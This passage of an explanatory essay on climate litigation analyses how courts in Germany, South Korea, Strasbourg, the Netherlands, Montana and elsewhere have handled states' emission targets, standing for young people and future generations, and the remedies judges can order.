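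The two conclusions are consistent because they require different proof. To hold that the Act breaks the temperature limit, a judge needs a figure that the Act exceeds. But a judge can hold that the Act exposes people to a serious loss of freedom even if only some of the plausible figures lead to that loss, as those in the first two rows of the table do.

### What parliament had to add

The court left the 2030 target in force. It declared the provisions on emissions up to 2030 incompatible with fundamental rights only insofar as they lacked adequate rules for updating the targets from 2031. It gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to enact those rules.

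The court explains in paragraphs 248 to 254 that even a few more lines in a statute can reduce the danger it described, because early notice makes later cuts less painful. If the law announces that transport will have very little left to emit from a certain year, manufacturers have a reason to develop other vehicles, and people can take the change into account when they choose a job or a place to live. The state cannot design all these changes itself, but telling everyone when to expect them gives people time to adapt, so the limit takes away less freedom when it arrives.

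The court accepted that parliament could not have fixed the whole path to 2050 in 2019, and it warned that fixing a path too early could even waste better options. But parliament had to set further targets early enough and in enough detail to guide planning, with emissions falling until Germany reached climate neutrality. The law's instruction that the government set further targets in 2025 did not ensure this. Parliament also had to set the total emissions allowed itself or give the government proper criteria for doing so. The Bundestag's approval of a government ordinance could not replace legislation, because passing a law involves a public debate in which the opposition takes part.

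A rule against postponing too much of the burden still allows a weak policy if the cuts are steady. If Germany had cut its carbon dioxide emissions in a straight line from the roughly 0.7 gigatonnes that the annex allowed in 2020 to zero in 2050, everyone would have had 30 years' notice and nobody would have faced a sudden stop. But the country would have emitted about 10.7 gigatonnes in total, 4 gigatonnes more than the Advisory Council's budget. To prevent this, paragraph 255 requires any path after 2030 to stay within the remaining budget, although the court had just explained that it could not treat the budget as an exact limit.

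Judges therefore apply the strict test to the timing of the cuts and review the emissions total much more loosely. Claimants would still have some arguments against a smooth path to 2°C, because parliament must adapt the law to new scientific findings and justify any move to a weaker climate goal. But a government that published a detailed and even path with a generous total would be hard to defeat on the freedom argument alone.

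### Whose freedom the ruling protects

The right the court enforced belonged to people already alive, although the court speaks of spreading freedom "across generations". It notes in paragraph 131 that the complainants can themselves expect to experience the cuts after 2030. German lawyers call the state's duty towards people not yet born "objective", meaning that it binds the state although no one holds a matching right. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* accordingly describes the court's invention as a duty to respect the rights that living generations will have in the future.

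Like any claim based on living people's rights, this one leaves out harm that comes after their lifetimes. The court cites the IPCC's warning that warming of between about 1.5°C and 2°C could set off changes in the ice sheets that raise the sea by several metres over hundreds or thousands of years. Article 20a does cover that later harm, since the court reads it in paragraph 193 as requiring the present generation to leave nature in a condition that does not force its successors into "radical abstinence". In *Neubauer*, though, the clause supported a claim brought by living people, none of whom could have sued on it alone.

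The freedom argument also did not help the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal. They do not live under German law, so German restrictions after 2030 will not apply to them, and the court dismissed this part of their case at the outset (paragraph 132). Many of the people warming will hurt most are in the same position. Intertemporal freedom protects people from the burden of a late and abrupt climate policy, but not directly from floods or heat, which still fall under the duty of protection and its lenient test.

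### The same gap in South Korean law

South Korea's climate statute, the Framework Act on Carbon Neutrality, dates from September 2021, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. JURIST's *South Korea's Constitutional Court mandates concrete carbon-reduction targets through 2049* reports that the Act required emissions to fall 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030 but set no figures for 2031 to 2049, a gap similar to the one in the German law. Four groups sued, beginning in 2020, and the plaintiffs eventually numbered 255, many of them children or teenagers.

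South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled partly in the plaintiffs' favor on 29 August 2024. It found that the law had to provide for the period from 2031 to 2049 and gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to amend it. The Independent's *Court orders South Korea to specify plans to cut carbon emissions* reports that the court did not demand a more ambitious target for 2030 and rejected the claim that the government needed more specific plans to carry out its policy. International IDEA still listed the case as in progress when it checked in April 2026.

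In both countries, the judges accepted a near-term target that the claimants considered too low, but objected that no figures were set for the years after it. A court can criticise a missing figure more easily than a low one, because it does not have to decide what the figure should have been.

The Korean court took a different legal route. Daum News' *Constitutional Court rules carbon neutrality act fails to protect rights* reports that the law failed because it did not sufficiently protect people's basic rights, which resembles the ground on which the German complainants lost. The constitutions may explain part of the difference. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* traces the ruling to Article 35 of the Korean constitution, which gives people a right to a healthy environment. The Basic Law contains no such individual right, so the German judges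 based their ruling on freedom instead. The Korean court had a similar concern about timing, and thought that leaving the later targets undefined shifted too much of the burden to future generations.

It is harder to tell how far the Korean judges went beyond the rights of living people. University College Cork's *Case Law Database* states that the missing targets violated the constitutional rights of future generations, whereas Daum News mentions only people's basic rights. Baek and Ahn (2025) list the judgment as available only in Korean, so many foreign lawyers will know it from summaries. Summaries of *Neubauer* also said that future generations' constitutional rights had been violated, which the German judgment contradicts.

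## How international courts have strengthened the national duty

Germany's parliament could repeal the climate law that the judges reviewed in *Neubauer*, but it cannot change a treaty without the agreement of the other countries that joined it. A state also may not use its national law to justify breaking a treaty, and its treaty obligations continue when a new government takes office. If an international court finds a climate duty in a treaty, a government that abolishes its climate law still has that duty.

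International courts have no police, so a government can ignore a ruling and put up with the criticism. It can also leave some treaties. The ECHR lets a long-standing member withdraw on six months' notice, but withdrawal would also end the country's other obligations under the Convention, including those on torture and unfair trials.

### A right to protection from climate change

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women with an average age of 73. The association and four individual women argued that heatwaves endangered their health and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Swiss courts dismissed their case without ruling on that argument. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), 16 of the 17 judges found that Switzerland had breached Article 8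 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It was the first time the court had found that a state violated the Convention by doing too little to limit climate change.

The court's earlier environmental cases usually concerned one identifiable source of harm, such as a steelworks, and the people who lived near it. Greenhouse gases come from countless everyday activities in every country and cause harm through a long chain of physical effects. The judges therefore adapted the earlier case law to climate change rather than applying it directly.

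The Strasbourg judges reasoned that scientific evidence linked emissions to illness and death, that governments had accepted this evidence, and that states control the activities that cause the emissions. Because rights under the ECHR must be effective in practice, they concluded that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court had also relied on the right to life under Article 2. The Strasbourg judges found it unnecessary to decide whether that right applied, but said that the principles under the two articles were largely the same.

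Article 8 requires states to adopt regulations capable of limiting climate change and to apply them in practice. Each state must cut its emissions substantially and progressively, aiming to reach net neutrality, in principle, within the next three decades. It also needs interim targets, partly to avoid leaving a disproportionate burden to future generations, and should put these targets into binding national law.

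The European Court of Human Rights gives states little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what targets to set, because the threat is grave and states have already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. It gives them wide discretion over how to meet those targets. A government must have a target, but it may choose, for example, between a carbon tax and a ban on gas boilers.

### What the judges look for

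The court listed five things that national authorities must have given due regard to. The table lists them alongside facts the court recorded about Switzerland, based on the law as it stood on 14 February 2024.

| What the court examines | The Swiss position |
|---|---|
| A date for carbon neutrality, with a carbon budget or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions | Net zero by 2050, in an Act not yet in force, and no carbon budget |
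| Interim targets and pathways capable of meeting the national goal | Targets for 2021 to 2024 and from 2031, but none for 2025 to 2030 |
| Evidence that the state is meeting its targets | A missed target of 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020; the average cut from 2013 to 2020 was about 11 per cent |
| Targets kept up to date with due diligence and the best available evidence | A 20 per cent target in a 2011 law, although a government assessment in 2009 had pointed to 25 to 40 per cent for industrialised countries |
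| Timely, appropriate and consistent action | An Act that left the government to propose the concrete measures "in good time" |

A failure on one point does not automatically put a state in breach, because the court assesses the policy as a whole. Switzerland had failed on several points. The most obvious was the gap between 2025 and 2030, which was clear from the statutes alone. The German and South Korean courts objected to a similar gap after 2030.

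Switzerland defended its lack of a carbon budget by arguing that there was no established method for calculating one. The judges were not convinced that a state could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying them, and they cited *Neubauer*, in which the German court rejected the argument that a national budget is impossible to determine. The association had estimated Switzerland's budget by dividing the global budget from 2020 onwards by population. This gave Switzerland 0.44 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, which the country's planned emissions would use up by about 2034.

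The European Court of Human Rights noted that Switzerland was allowing itself more than an equal per-person share of the world's remaining emissions, but it did not make equal shares the rule. It also said that the Paris Agreement's global goals are not enough to judge whether a state has complied with the European Convention on Human Rights, since each state must define its own path to carbon neutrality. The judgment is therefore much clearer about a state with no carbon budget than about one with a generous budget. A claimant who argues that a published budget is too large will still have to persuade a court to accept a way of dividing the remaining emissions.

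The court left Switzerland to choose how to comply, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. The court's judgments mainly declare whether a state has broken the ECHR, and it considered the subject too complex for detailed instructions. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee found the implementation insufficient and asked Switzerland for another report in 2026.

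The judgment formally binds only Switzerland. However, Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024) explains that the court's interpretation becomes part of the ECHR itself and applies beyond this case. Courts in other member states now have an authoritative reading of Article 8 to use when they hear climate claims under it.

### The association won and its members could not

The European Court of Human Rights rejected the claims of all four individual women, holding that they were not "victims" of a violation. An ordinary test for victim status would let almost anybody challenge national climate policy, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow people to sue simply in the public interest. Individuals must therefore show that they face especially intense exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection, a threshold the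 court called "especially high". It accepted that heatwaves had affected the women's quality of life, but none had shown a critical medical condition that neither sensible precautions nor the measures available in Switzerland could relieve.

The judges also worried that if the rules on who could sue were too strict for everybody, even an obvious government failure might never reach them, so they allowed associations to sue. An association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people in the country, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of those people could have sued alone. The KlimaSeniorinnen could therefore win a case on behalf of women whose individual claims the court rejected.

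This makes a well-organised association almost essential, although the court has not completely excluded individuals. The applicant in *Müllner v. Austria* has multiple sclerosis and his symptoms worsen in the heat, so he has a much stronger argument about personal exposure than the Swiss women had.

People abroad have a harder time suing a state over its emissions. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the court rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young people from Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others. It held that the other 32 states did not have jurisdiction over the applicants merely because emissions cross borders, and that the applicants should have taken their case against Portugal to the Portuguese courts first. Columbia Law School reports that the judges feared turning the ECHR into a global climate treaty that anyone in the world could invoke.

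The unborn have no rights under the judgment either. The court said that a state's obligations under the ECHR extend to people currently alive within its jurisdiction. But like the German court, it observed that future generations have no say in today's decisions, and it treated the resulting risk of short-term thinking as an additional justification for judicial review.

### Judge Eicke's dissent

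Tim Eicke, the British judge, was the only one to vote against the finding on Article 8. He shared the majority's view of the danger and agreed that Switzerland had violated the association's right of access to a court. But he thought his colleagues had invented a right with no basis in the ECHR.

As evidence, he pointed out that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had repeatedly proposed adding a right to a healthy environment to the ECHR, and that the member states had never agreed. This is a fair reason for caution, but it is not conclusive, because the court had already been applying Article 8 to pollution that seriously harmed people without any such addition. The right it recognised in the Swiss case also protects people from serious harm, not the environment for its own sake.

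Eicke's argument from the Paris Agreement is harder to answer. The Kyoto Protocol set binding national targets for some countries. In Paris, governments deliberately replaced that system with one in which each country sets its own contribution according to its circumstances. The ECHR sets the same minimum standard for every member. The majority dealt with this by letting each state choose its own path, but it also gave all of them roughly three decades to reach neutrality. Although the majority qualified that deadline with the words "in principle", a shared deadline is hard to reconcile with a climate regime in which richer countries are expected to do more.

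Eicke also doubted that the court had the expertise. Switzerland's latest report to the UN climate bodies ran to 297 pages, and 21 specialists had reviewed one of its earlier submissions. Judges can see without specialist help that a law contains no target for 2025 to 2030, but they might well need such help to decide a claim that a state's complete set of targets was too weak. His objection will therefore carry more weight as governments fill the obvious gaps in their laws.

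Finally, Eicke warned the court not to appear to count the result of a referendum against Switzerland. Voters had rejected a stronger climate law in June 2021, which helped to create the gap after 2020. The court's majority replied that the gap existed regardless of how a country makes its laws, and that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority". Under this reasoning, a later government that wins an election on a promise to abandon climate targets is still bound by the duty. Eicke was right that this is a large claim for an international court to make, though every human right restricts what a majority may do.

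### Oil licences in Norway

In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (October 2025), the court applied the new duty to a single government decision. Two environmental organisations and several young people challenged licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea, after losing in Norway's Supreme Court in 2020. Norway had issued the licences without fully assessing the emissions from burning the oil, mostly abroad.

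Again, the court accepted the organisations as applicants but not the individuals. It held that before a state approves oil production, it must assess the effects on the climate in good time and in good faith. The assessment must include emissions from burning the fuel in other countries, and the state must consult the public while the options are still open. The court found no violation, because Norway could still make the assessment before it allowed any production. Under the ruling, campaigners can enforce these procedural duties against a project, but a government that has met them can still approve it.

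### Advisory opinions

International courts can also state the law without deciding a dispute, by giving an advisory opinion on a legal question from a body entitled to ask it. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but the law it describes does, so a government that rejects the opinion has to argue that the court misread the law. Setzer and Higham count three such opinions on climate change. The earliest came in May 2024 from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which treated greenhouse gases as marine pollution.

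The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, published opinion OC-32/25 on 3 July 2025 at the request of Chile and Colombia. The court recognised a right to a healthy climate and held that this right protects the collective interest of future generations as well as living people. States owe "enhanced" due diligence, which means they must identify the risks, set ambitious targets using the best available science and check the results. They must also supervise companies and require them to disclose their emissions and assess how their business affects the climate and human rights.

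The Inter-American Court also classed the ban on causing irreversible damage to the vital balance of ecosystems as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by treaty. A later government would find this kind of duty harder to escape than any other in international law. The court expects judges in countries that have joined the American Convention to take account of its opinions, but the United States and Canada have not joined.

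The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, gave its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It found that states have obligations under the climate treaties and also under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law. Customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The ICJ called this standard stringent, although what it requires varies with a country's means. A state may not wait for complete scientific certainty before acting.

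Customary law makes the duty more durable because it also binds states that are not parties to the climate treaties. A state that withdraws from the Paris Agreement no longer has to follow its rules on national climate plans, but must still exercise due diligence. The customary duty is much less specific, however, with no timetable or deadline for submitting a new target.

The ICJ also said that a state can break international law by failing to pass and enforce the rules needed to limit private companies' emissions, though it is not responsible for a company's emissions merely because the company operates on its territory. Fossil fuel licences and subsidies are among the things the court said might put a state in breach. States must also take future generations' interests into account when carrying out existing obligations, but the court did not give those generations a claim of their own.

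Prakken d'Oliveira, a law firm that represented the Bonaire claimants, says in its statement *The Hague District Court orders the State of the Netherlands* that the ICJ ruled that states must limit warming to 1.5°C and show maximum ambition in their climate plans, given their wealth and past emissions. This slightly overstates the temperature duty if it means that each state must guarantee the result, because states are required to exercise due diligence.

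On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the ICJ's opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Nearly three quarters of the UN's 193 members have now publicly supported the opinion, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss it as just the view of 15 judges, though the vote did not make it binding. The Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for a separate climate opinion in May 2025.

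### The rules at work in Bonaire

Setzer and Higham describe a cycle in which national cases help shape international rulings, which then support new national cases. For example, the Hague District Court issued the first *Urgenda* order in 2015, and on 28 January 2026 it applied later international rulings in a case about Bonaire, which is part of the Netherlands.

Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. The Netherlands* records that the court admitted Greenpeace's claim but not those of the eight residents, distinguishing between associations and individuals as the Strasbourg court had. The Hague District Court found violations of Article 8 and of Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. Its summary, *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, explains that the state had treated the islanders differently from people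 in the European Netherlands without good reason.

The order follows the Strasbourg list closely. Within 18 months, by late July 2027, the state must put binding economy-wide emission targets into national law, with interim targets for the period up to 2050. According to Wijn & Stael's *ESG litigation under the WAMCA*, it must also disclose how much the country may still emit. By 2030, the state must have a plan ready to adapt Bonaire to climate change. The Strasbourg judges had said that states need adaptation measures as well as emissions cuts, but had not needed to examine Switzerland's adaptation measures.

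Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) confirms that the court's order prescribes no specific figures and that parliament decides how to meet the targets. In *Urgenda*, the same court had ordered an emissions cut of at least 25 per cent. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls the new remedy procedural and "dialogue-oriented", and links it to the contested politics around the ruling. This remedy is easier to defend against the charge that judges are making policy, but it leaves the government considerable room to choose weak targets and argue about them later.

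The order still changes the legal position. According to NL Times, the state's lawyer had described the existing climate targets as goals to strive for. If those targets become binding, a future cabinet that wants to drop them will have to change the law and then explain to a court how the new law satisfies Article 8.

Cannon reports in *Dutch court draws on ICJ Advisory Opinion* that the court relied on the opinions of both the ICJ and the Inter-American Court. The Netherlands has never joined the American Convention, so the Inter-American opinion could not bind it even indirectly, and the Dutch judges could use it only because they found its reasoning helpful. The findings under Articles 8 and 14 of the ECHR have a firmer basis because the ECHR binds the Netherlands.

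A higher court may disagree with the Bonaire ruling. Dutch News' *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling* (2026) reports that the government announced an appeal on 10 April 2026, after ministers concluded that the ruling was "substantively flawed". In a letter about the decision, the cabinet said officials were already working on a climate plan for the Dutch Caribbean.

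## Who may sue for people not yet born

Legal systems differ on who may bring a claim for people not yet born. In the Bonaire case, the judges heard Greenpeace's claim but turned away the eight islanders who had sued with it. In Montana, judges heard sixteen young people without asking whether climate change hurt them more than anyone else. Legal systems also differ on whether the claimant is enforcing a right that belongs to the unborn or only a state duty that happens to benefit them.

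### Children who sued for later generations

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked a court to make the environment secretary cancel the country's logging licences. They claimed to represent their own generation and generations not yet born. The trial judge dismissed the case, but in July 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines revived it in *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* and accepted that the children could sue on behalf of future generations.

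The Philippine constitution protects people's right to a balanced and healthful ecology. The court reasoned that minors who assert this right are also performing their obligation to protect it for the generations to come (reproduced in HURIGHTS OSAKA, 1993). The judges therefore spoke of later generations as having the right too. But the children could sue on their own right, so the case did not depend on the rights of later generations. The court sent the dispute back for trial without cancelling any licences.

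Courts in Bangladesh and India have cited the ruling, and since 2010 Philippine court rules have let any citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of generations yet unborn. Justice Marvic Leonen of the Philippines objected to such suits in a 2014 case about a US warship that ran aground on a Philippine reef. He argued that a judgment normally binds everyone in whose name it was sought, so the failure of a badly prepared claim could bind people who never chose their representatives. Claimants can avoid this danger by suing only for themselves, and they lose little by doing so, because an order to stop logging protects the same forest whoever obtained it.

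### Colombia's young claimants

Twenty-five young Colombians sued their government in 2018 over deforestation in the Amazon, which they said threatened their own rights to life, health and a healthy environment. They used a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting an individual's fundamental rights. A lower court thought this was the wrong procedure for a harm that affected everyone. Colombia's Supreme Court disagreed and ruled for the claimants that April.

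The Colombian judges went further than those in the Philippines. They wrote of the environmental rights of future generations and derived from them a duty of restraint that limits what people alive now may do. They also declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights, so they evidently did not think that only living people can hold rights. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (Pedersen and Sulyok, 2024) cites the ruling as one that uses "future generations" only for people not yet born. However, the claimants were alive, and the court heard their case because their own rights were under threat.

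### Associations with a general aim

A Dutch association or foundation can sue for other people only if its founding rules cover their interests. Urgenda's rules commit it to a sustainable society. In 2015 the Hague District Court accepted that this aim extends across generations, so Urgenda could sue for people not yet born as well as for current residents. The court relied on the state's duty of care and gave the unborn no rights. It also found that the 886 individuals who had joined the case had no separate interest. The higher courts did not decide whether Urgenda could sue for people not yet born.

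In the Netherlands, the court only has to read the organisation's rules and check that it actually pursues its aims, which is much easier than deciding whether an unborn person can be a party. The European Court of Human Rights' rule on associations has a similar effect. An organisation can also remain a party through ten years of appeals, during which a child claimant would grow up and any individual claimant might die. But the Dutch approach depends on an ordinary statute that parliament can tighten, and politicians have already moved to restrict public-interest lawsuits.

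### A constitution that names future generations

Montana's 1972 constitution gives all persons an inalienable right to a clean and healthful environment (Article II) and requires the state and each person to maintain and improve that environment "for present and future generations" (Article IX). A state law nevertheless barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines. Sixteen people aged 2 to 18 challenged the law in March 2020, and in August 2023, after a seven-day trial, Judge Kathy Seeley held it unconstitutional. In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), six of the Montana Supreme Court's seven justices upheld her decision.

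The state argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that set them apart from other Montanans. The majority answered that the constitution gives the right to all persons, so an injury to it can be concrete even if everybody shares it. Otherwise, nobody could challenge the most harmful and widespread government actions. The state also argued that the constitution's framers had been thinking of local pollution and never discussed climate change. The majority replied that a constitutional right can cover pollutants that nobody understood in 1972, just as free speech covers the internet.

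The plaintiffs' injury was Montana's law itself, which stopped officials from examining emissions although the state had a duty to protect the environment. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to show that the law had caused global warming, and a court could cure their injury by striking it down. Courthouse News quotes Chief Justice Mike McGrath as saying that the focus was on "redressing their constitutional injuries", not on redressing climate change.

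The clause about future generations strengthened a claim that living people could already bring. The court read it together with the individual right and concluded that the protection is "anticipatory and preventative", so people can invoke it before the damage occurs. The judges also remarked that the clauses apply to future generations as well as present ones. But the plaintiffs won standing on their own right, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone could sue on a right belonging to the unborn.

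The victory was also limited. Seeley had refused at the outset to order a plan for reducing emissions or to appoint an expert to review one. According to the Montana Supreme Court's synopsis, the justices left later permit cases to settle whether a particular project needs an emissions analysis. Justice Jim Rice, the only dissenter, thought the injury was abstract because it was no different from that of the public as a whole. He also argued that the law had not caused the injury, since officials had not applied it to a specific permit in the case. Justice Dirk Sandefur voted with the majority but, Courthouse News reports, called the decision little more than a headline-grabber. That is too harsh, because officials can weigh emissions only if the law allows it, but the ruling does not require them to refuse any mine.

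### Refusals in Germany and Strasbourg

In *Neubauer*, the German court held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. The living complainants still won, but a claim brought only on behalf of people born in the next century would have failed.

Six young people from Portugal brought *Duarte Agostinho* to the Strasbourg court. The case failed on jurisdiction against 32 of the 33 states, and against Portugal because the applicants had not tried its courts first. The judges therefore did not rule on the applicants' arguments about the rights to life and private life, or on whether governments discriminate against the young, who will live with worsening heat for longer than older people.

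Under the decision, young people must satisfy the same rules on territory and national remedies as everyone else. A Portuguese child can still sue Portugal, but most of the emissions that will affect that child come from elsewhere.

### Why American federal courts have turned the young away

*Juliana v. United States* began in Oregon in 2015. The plaintiffs were 21 young people, an environmental organisation and "future generations", for whom the climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian. They argued that decades of federal support for fossil fuels had violated their constitutional rights, and asked the court to order the government to plan a phase-out.

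In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the plaintiffs by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that federal policy was plausibly a substantial cause. But American federal courts also require redressability, meaning that an order within the court's power must be likely to remedy the injury. The plaintiffs' own experts said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not stop climate change. A full national plan might do more, but judges would have had to supervise energy policy for decades. The plaintiffs spent years trying to revive the case with a narrower request, until the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand in March 2025. None of the appeal rulings decided whether "future generations" can be a party.

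The same lawyers represented the plaintiffs in *Juliana* and *Held*. The main difference between the cases is how the lawyers defined the injury. In *Juliana* it was climate change, which no judge can end, but in *Held* it was a statute that a judge could strike down. Montana's constitution also contains an environmental right that the federal constitution lacks.

In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three executive orders that promote fossil fuels. Dana Christensen, a federal judge in Montana, heard two days of testimony in September 2025. Drew reports in *Youth climate lawsuit seeks full Ninth Circuit hearing* that the plaintiffs point to Christensen's finding of "overwhelming evidence" that climate change was harming them. The judge still "reluctantly" dismissed the case that October because he thought their request was unworkable.

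A Ninth Circuit panel agreed on 2 June 2026. It found that the plaintiffs "can only speculate" that the orders caused the many agency actions they complained about (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy*, 2026). The panel also objected to the scale of the request, which would have reversed actions ranging from staff cuts and cancelled research grants to changes in the wording of government websites. On 10 August, the full court refused to rehear the case (Berg, *9th Circ. Won't Revisit Kids' Suit Over Trump's Energy EOs*, 2026).

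Julia Olson, the plaintiffs' chief lawyer, said that no appeals court had ever denied that it could review an unconstitutional executive order. The ruling is narrower than that. It was based on the missing link between these orders and the plaintiffs' injuries, and on the number of government actions they wanted to undo in one lawsuit. But her complaint has some force. A president can set a policy in one document and carry it out through hundreds of decisions, and under the panel's approach, opponents may have to challenge those decisions one at a time.

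*Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that 21 young people, aged 1 to 27, filed *Lighthiser v. EPA* on 16 November 2026 in the federal appeals court in Washington. The case challenges only the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. A court can reinstate a rule without supervising energy policy, so the new claim avoids the objection that defeated the previous one. It also seeks much less, since a win would restore only this rule and leave in force the orders the plaintiffs challenged in 2025.

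Another youth case dealt more directly with how governments value the future. When American agencies compare the costs and benefits of a rule, they discount later benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. At 3 per cent a year, $100 of damage avoided in 50 years counts as about $23 today, and in 100 years as about $5. Young plaintiffs argued that this practice discriminates against them. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim shortly before it heard *Lighthiser* in April 2026. The passage Adler quotes in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* shows that the claim failed on injury, causation and redressability. The people whom discounting affects most live furthest in the future and are the least able to meet any of those requirements.

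### Can people who do not exist hold rights?

Sceptics argue that a right needs a holder, and that people who do not exist cannot hold rights. Defenders reply that the right need only exist when the harm occurs. If a man hides a bomb under a school and sets it to explode in 20 years, he wrongs the pupils it kills, even though none of them had been born when he planted it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder difficulty, the non-identity problem, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A large change in energy policy alters where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. Somebody born in 2100 after a century of heavy emissions would probably never have existed under a stricter policy. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the emissions left her worse off. One answer is that a right can guarantee a minimum. If the state poisons her drinking water,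 it violates her right to safe water, even if she would not otherwise have existed. Environmental rights tend to have this form, since a judge asks whether the air or climate is safe enough, without comparing the claimant's life with another she might have led.

A duty without a right-holder avoids both problems, because the state can owe it no matter who is born. But someone still has to be allowed to enforce it. Courts in Germany and Montana have let living people use the duty to support claims about their own rights.

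The choice matters most when measures that protect the living do little for those who follow. Higher dykes may protect a coastal city's current residents for life, but they will not help for long if the sea keeps rising for centuries. In *Neubauer*, the judges accepted that such adaptation counts towards the duty to protect people's health. A government with duties only to the living can therefore build dykes and let emissions continue. A court can object only if the unborn have rights or the state has a separate duty like the one in Germany's constitution.

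The Maastricht Principles, which a group of human rights experts adopted on 3 February 2023, argue that future generations have human rights. They define future generations as people who do not yet exist but will. Their main legal argument is that the human rights treaties contain no time limit, so the rights in them also belong to future people. This inference is weak because the treaties contain other limits. The ECHR covers people within a state's jurisdiction, which the Strasbourg court interpreted in 2024 as people now alive.

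No government negotiated or signed the principles, so they are not binding. A judge may cite them as expert opinion, like any scholarly work, but cannot find that a state broke the law merely because it departed from them. The Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in September 2024, is not binding either.

### Children are not the same as future generations

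Much of the case law does not clearly distinguish children from people not yet born. Aoife Nolan, a specialist in children's rights, warns against treating children as proxies for future generations. Pedersen and Sulyok agree that courts sorely lack a clear distinction between the two groups, and point out that the state has different obligations to each.

A child has rights now, including the right to health, and a heatwave this summer can violate those rights. A court that treats the child mainly as a symbol of the future may overlook what the child needs today, such as a cooler classroom. Most child claimants in climate cases, however, complain about what they will suffer as adults. Treating children as stand-ins for future generations can also hurt the unborn, because the court may never look beyond those children's lifetimes.

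How far into the future legal protection extends also varies widely. Pedersen and Sulyok contrast the seventh-generation principle of the Six Nations of the Iroquois with official guidance in Wales. The Welsh guidance tells public bodies to look at least 10 years ahead and preferably 25, though most people who will be alive in 25 years have already been born.

Pedersen and Sulyok ask whether these lawsuits are really about the future, given that scientists now expect drastic effects within 15 to 20 years. They conclude that the lawsuits are, because judges could not have imposed new duties on states without the idea of future generations. This is convincing for *Neubauer*, where the argument depends on Article 20a, but it does not fit *Urgenda*, where the rights of current residents were enough.

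### What legal academics think

Martinez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. They asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects future generations and other groups and how much it should. On average, the academics thought the law should protect future generations about three times as much as it does. According to the Environmental Law Institute, they were also asked which groups could be granted standing. More than two thirds of respondents saw some legal basis for future generations to sue, even those living over 100 years from now. They considered environmental and constitutional law the most promising areas.

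A separate survey of more than 1,000 American adults also found support for greater protection. The same two researchers examine the opinions of non-lawyers in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), where they question the assumption that only specialists find such ideas attractive.

The results are good evidence that many academic lawyers take the idea seriously, but poor evidence of what courts will do. Academics interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer. Several of the best-known victories came from the Netherlands, Germany and Colombia, which have civil-law systems, while most English-speaking countries have common-law systems. A respondent may also see some legal basis for standing without expecting a judge to grant it. In the United States, federal judges have so far refused to let even living children challenge national energy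 policy.

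## What judges can order and where politics begins

A claimant who has standing and proves a breach still has to ask for something a judge is willing to order. In the United States, federal judges turned away young claimants partly because the orders the claimants wanted would have involved courts in running energy policy. Judges elsewhere have been willing to grant some remedies. The table lists six, roughly in order of how tightly they bind the government.

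| Remedy | Example | What the government must do | What it may choose | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Belgium, 2021 | Nothing specific | How to respond | Claimants go back to court |
| Annulment of a plan | Ireland, 2020 | Write a plan that satisfies the statute | The measures in the plan | Somebody compares the new plan with the statute |
| Deadline to legislate | Germany, 2021; South Korea, 2024 | Amend the law by a set date | The figures, within limits | The date passes without an adequate law |
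| Order to take further measures | France, 2021 | Do enough to meet an existing target | Which measures to take | The court reviews progress in later hearings |
| Numerical target | Netherlands, 2015; Belgium, 2023 | Cut emissions by at least a set percentage | The measures, and any larger cut | Emissions statistics |
| Supervision by a commission | Pakistan, 2015 | Carry out its own climate policy | Details the policy leaves open | The commission reports on progress |

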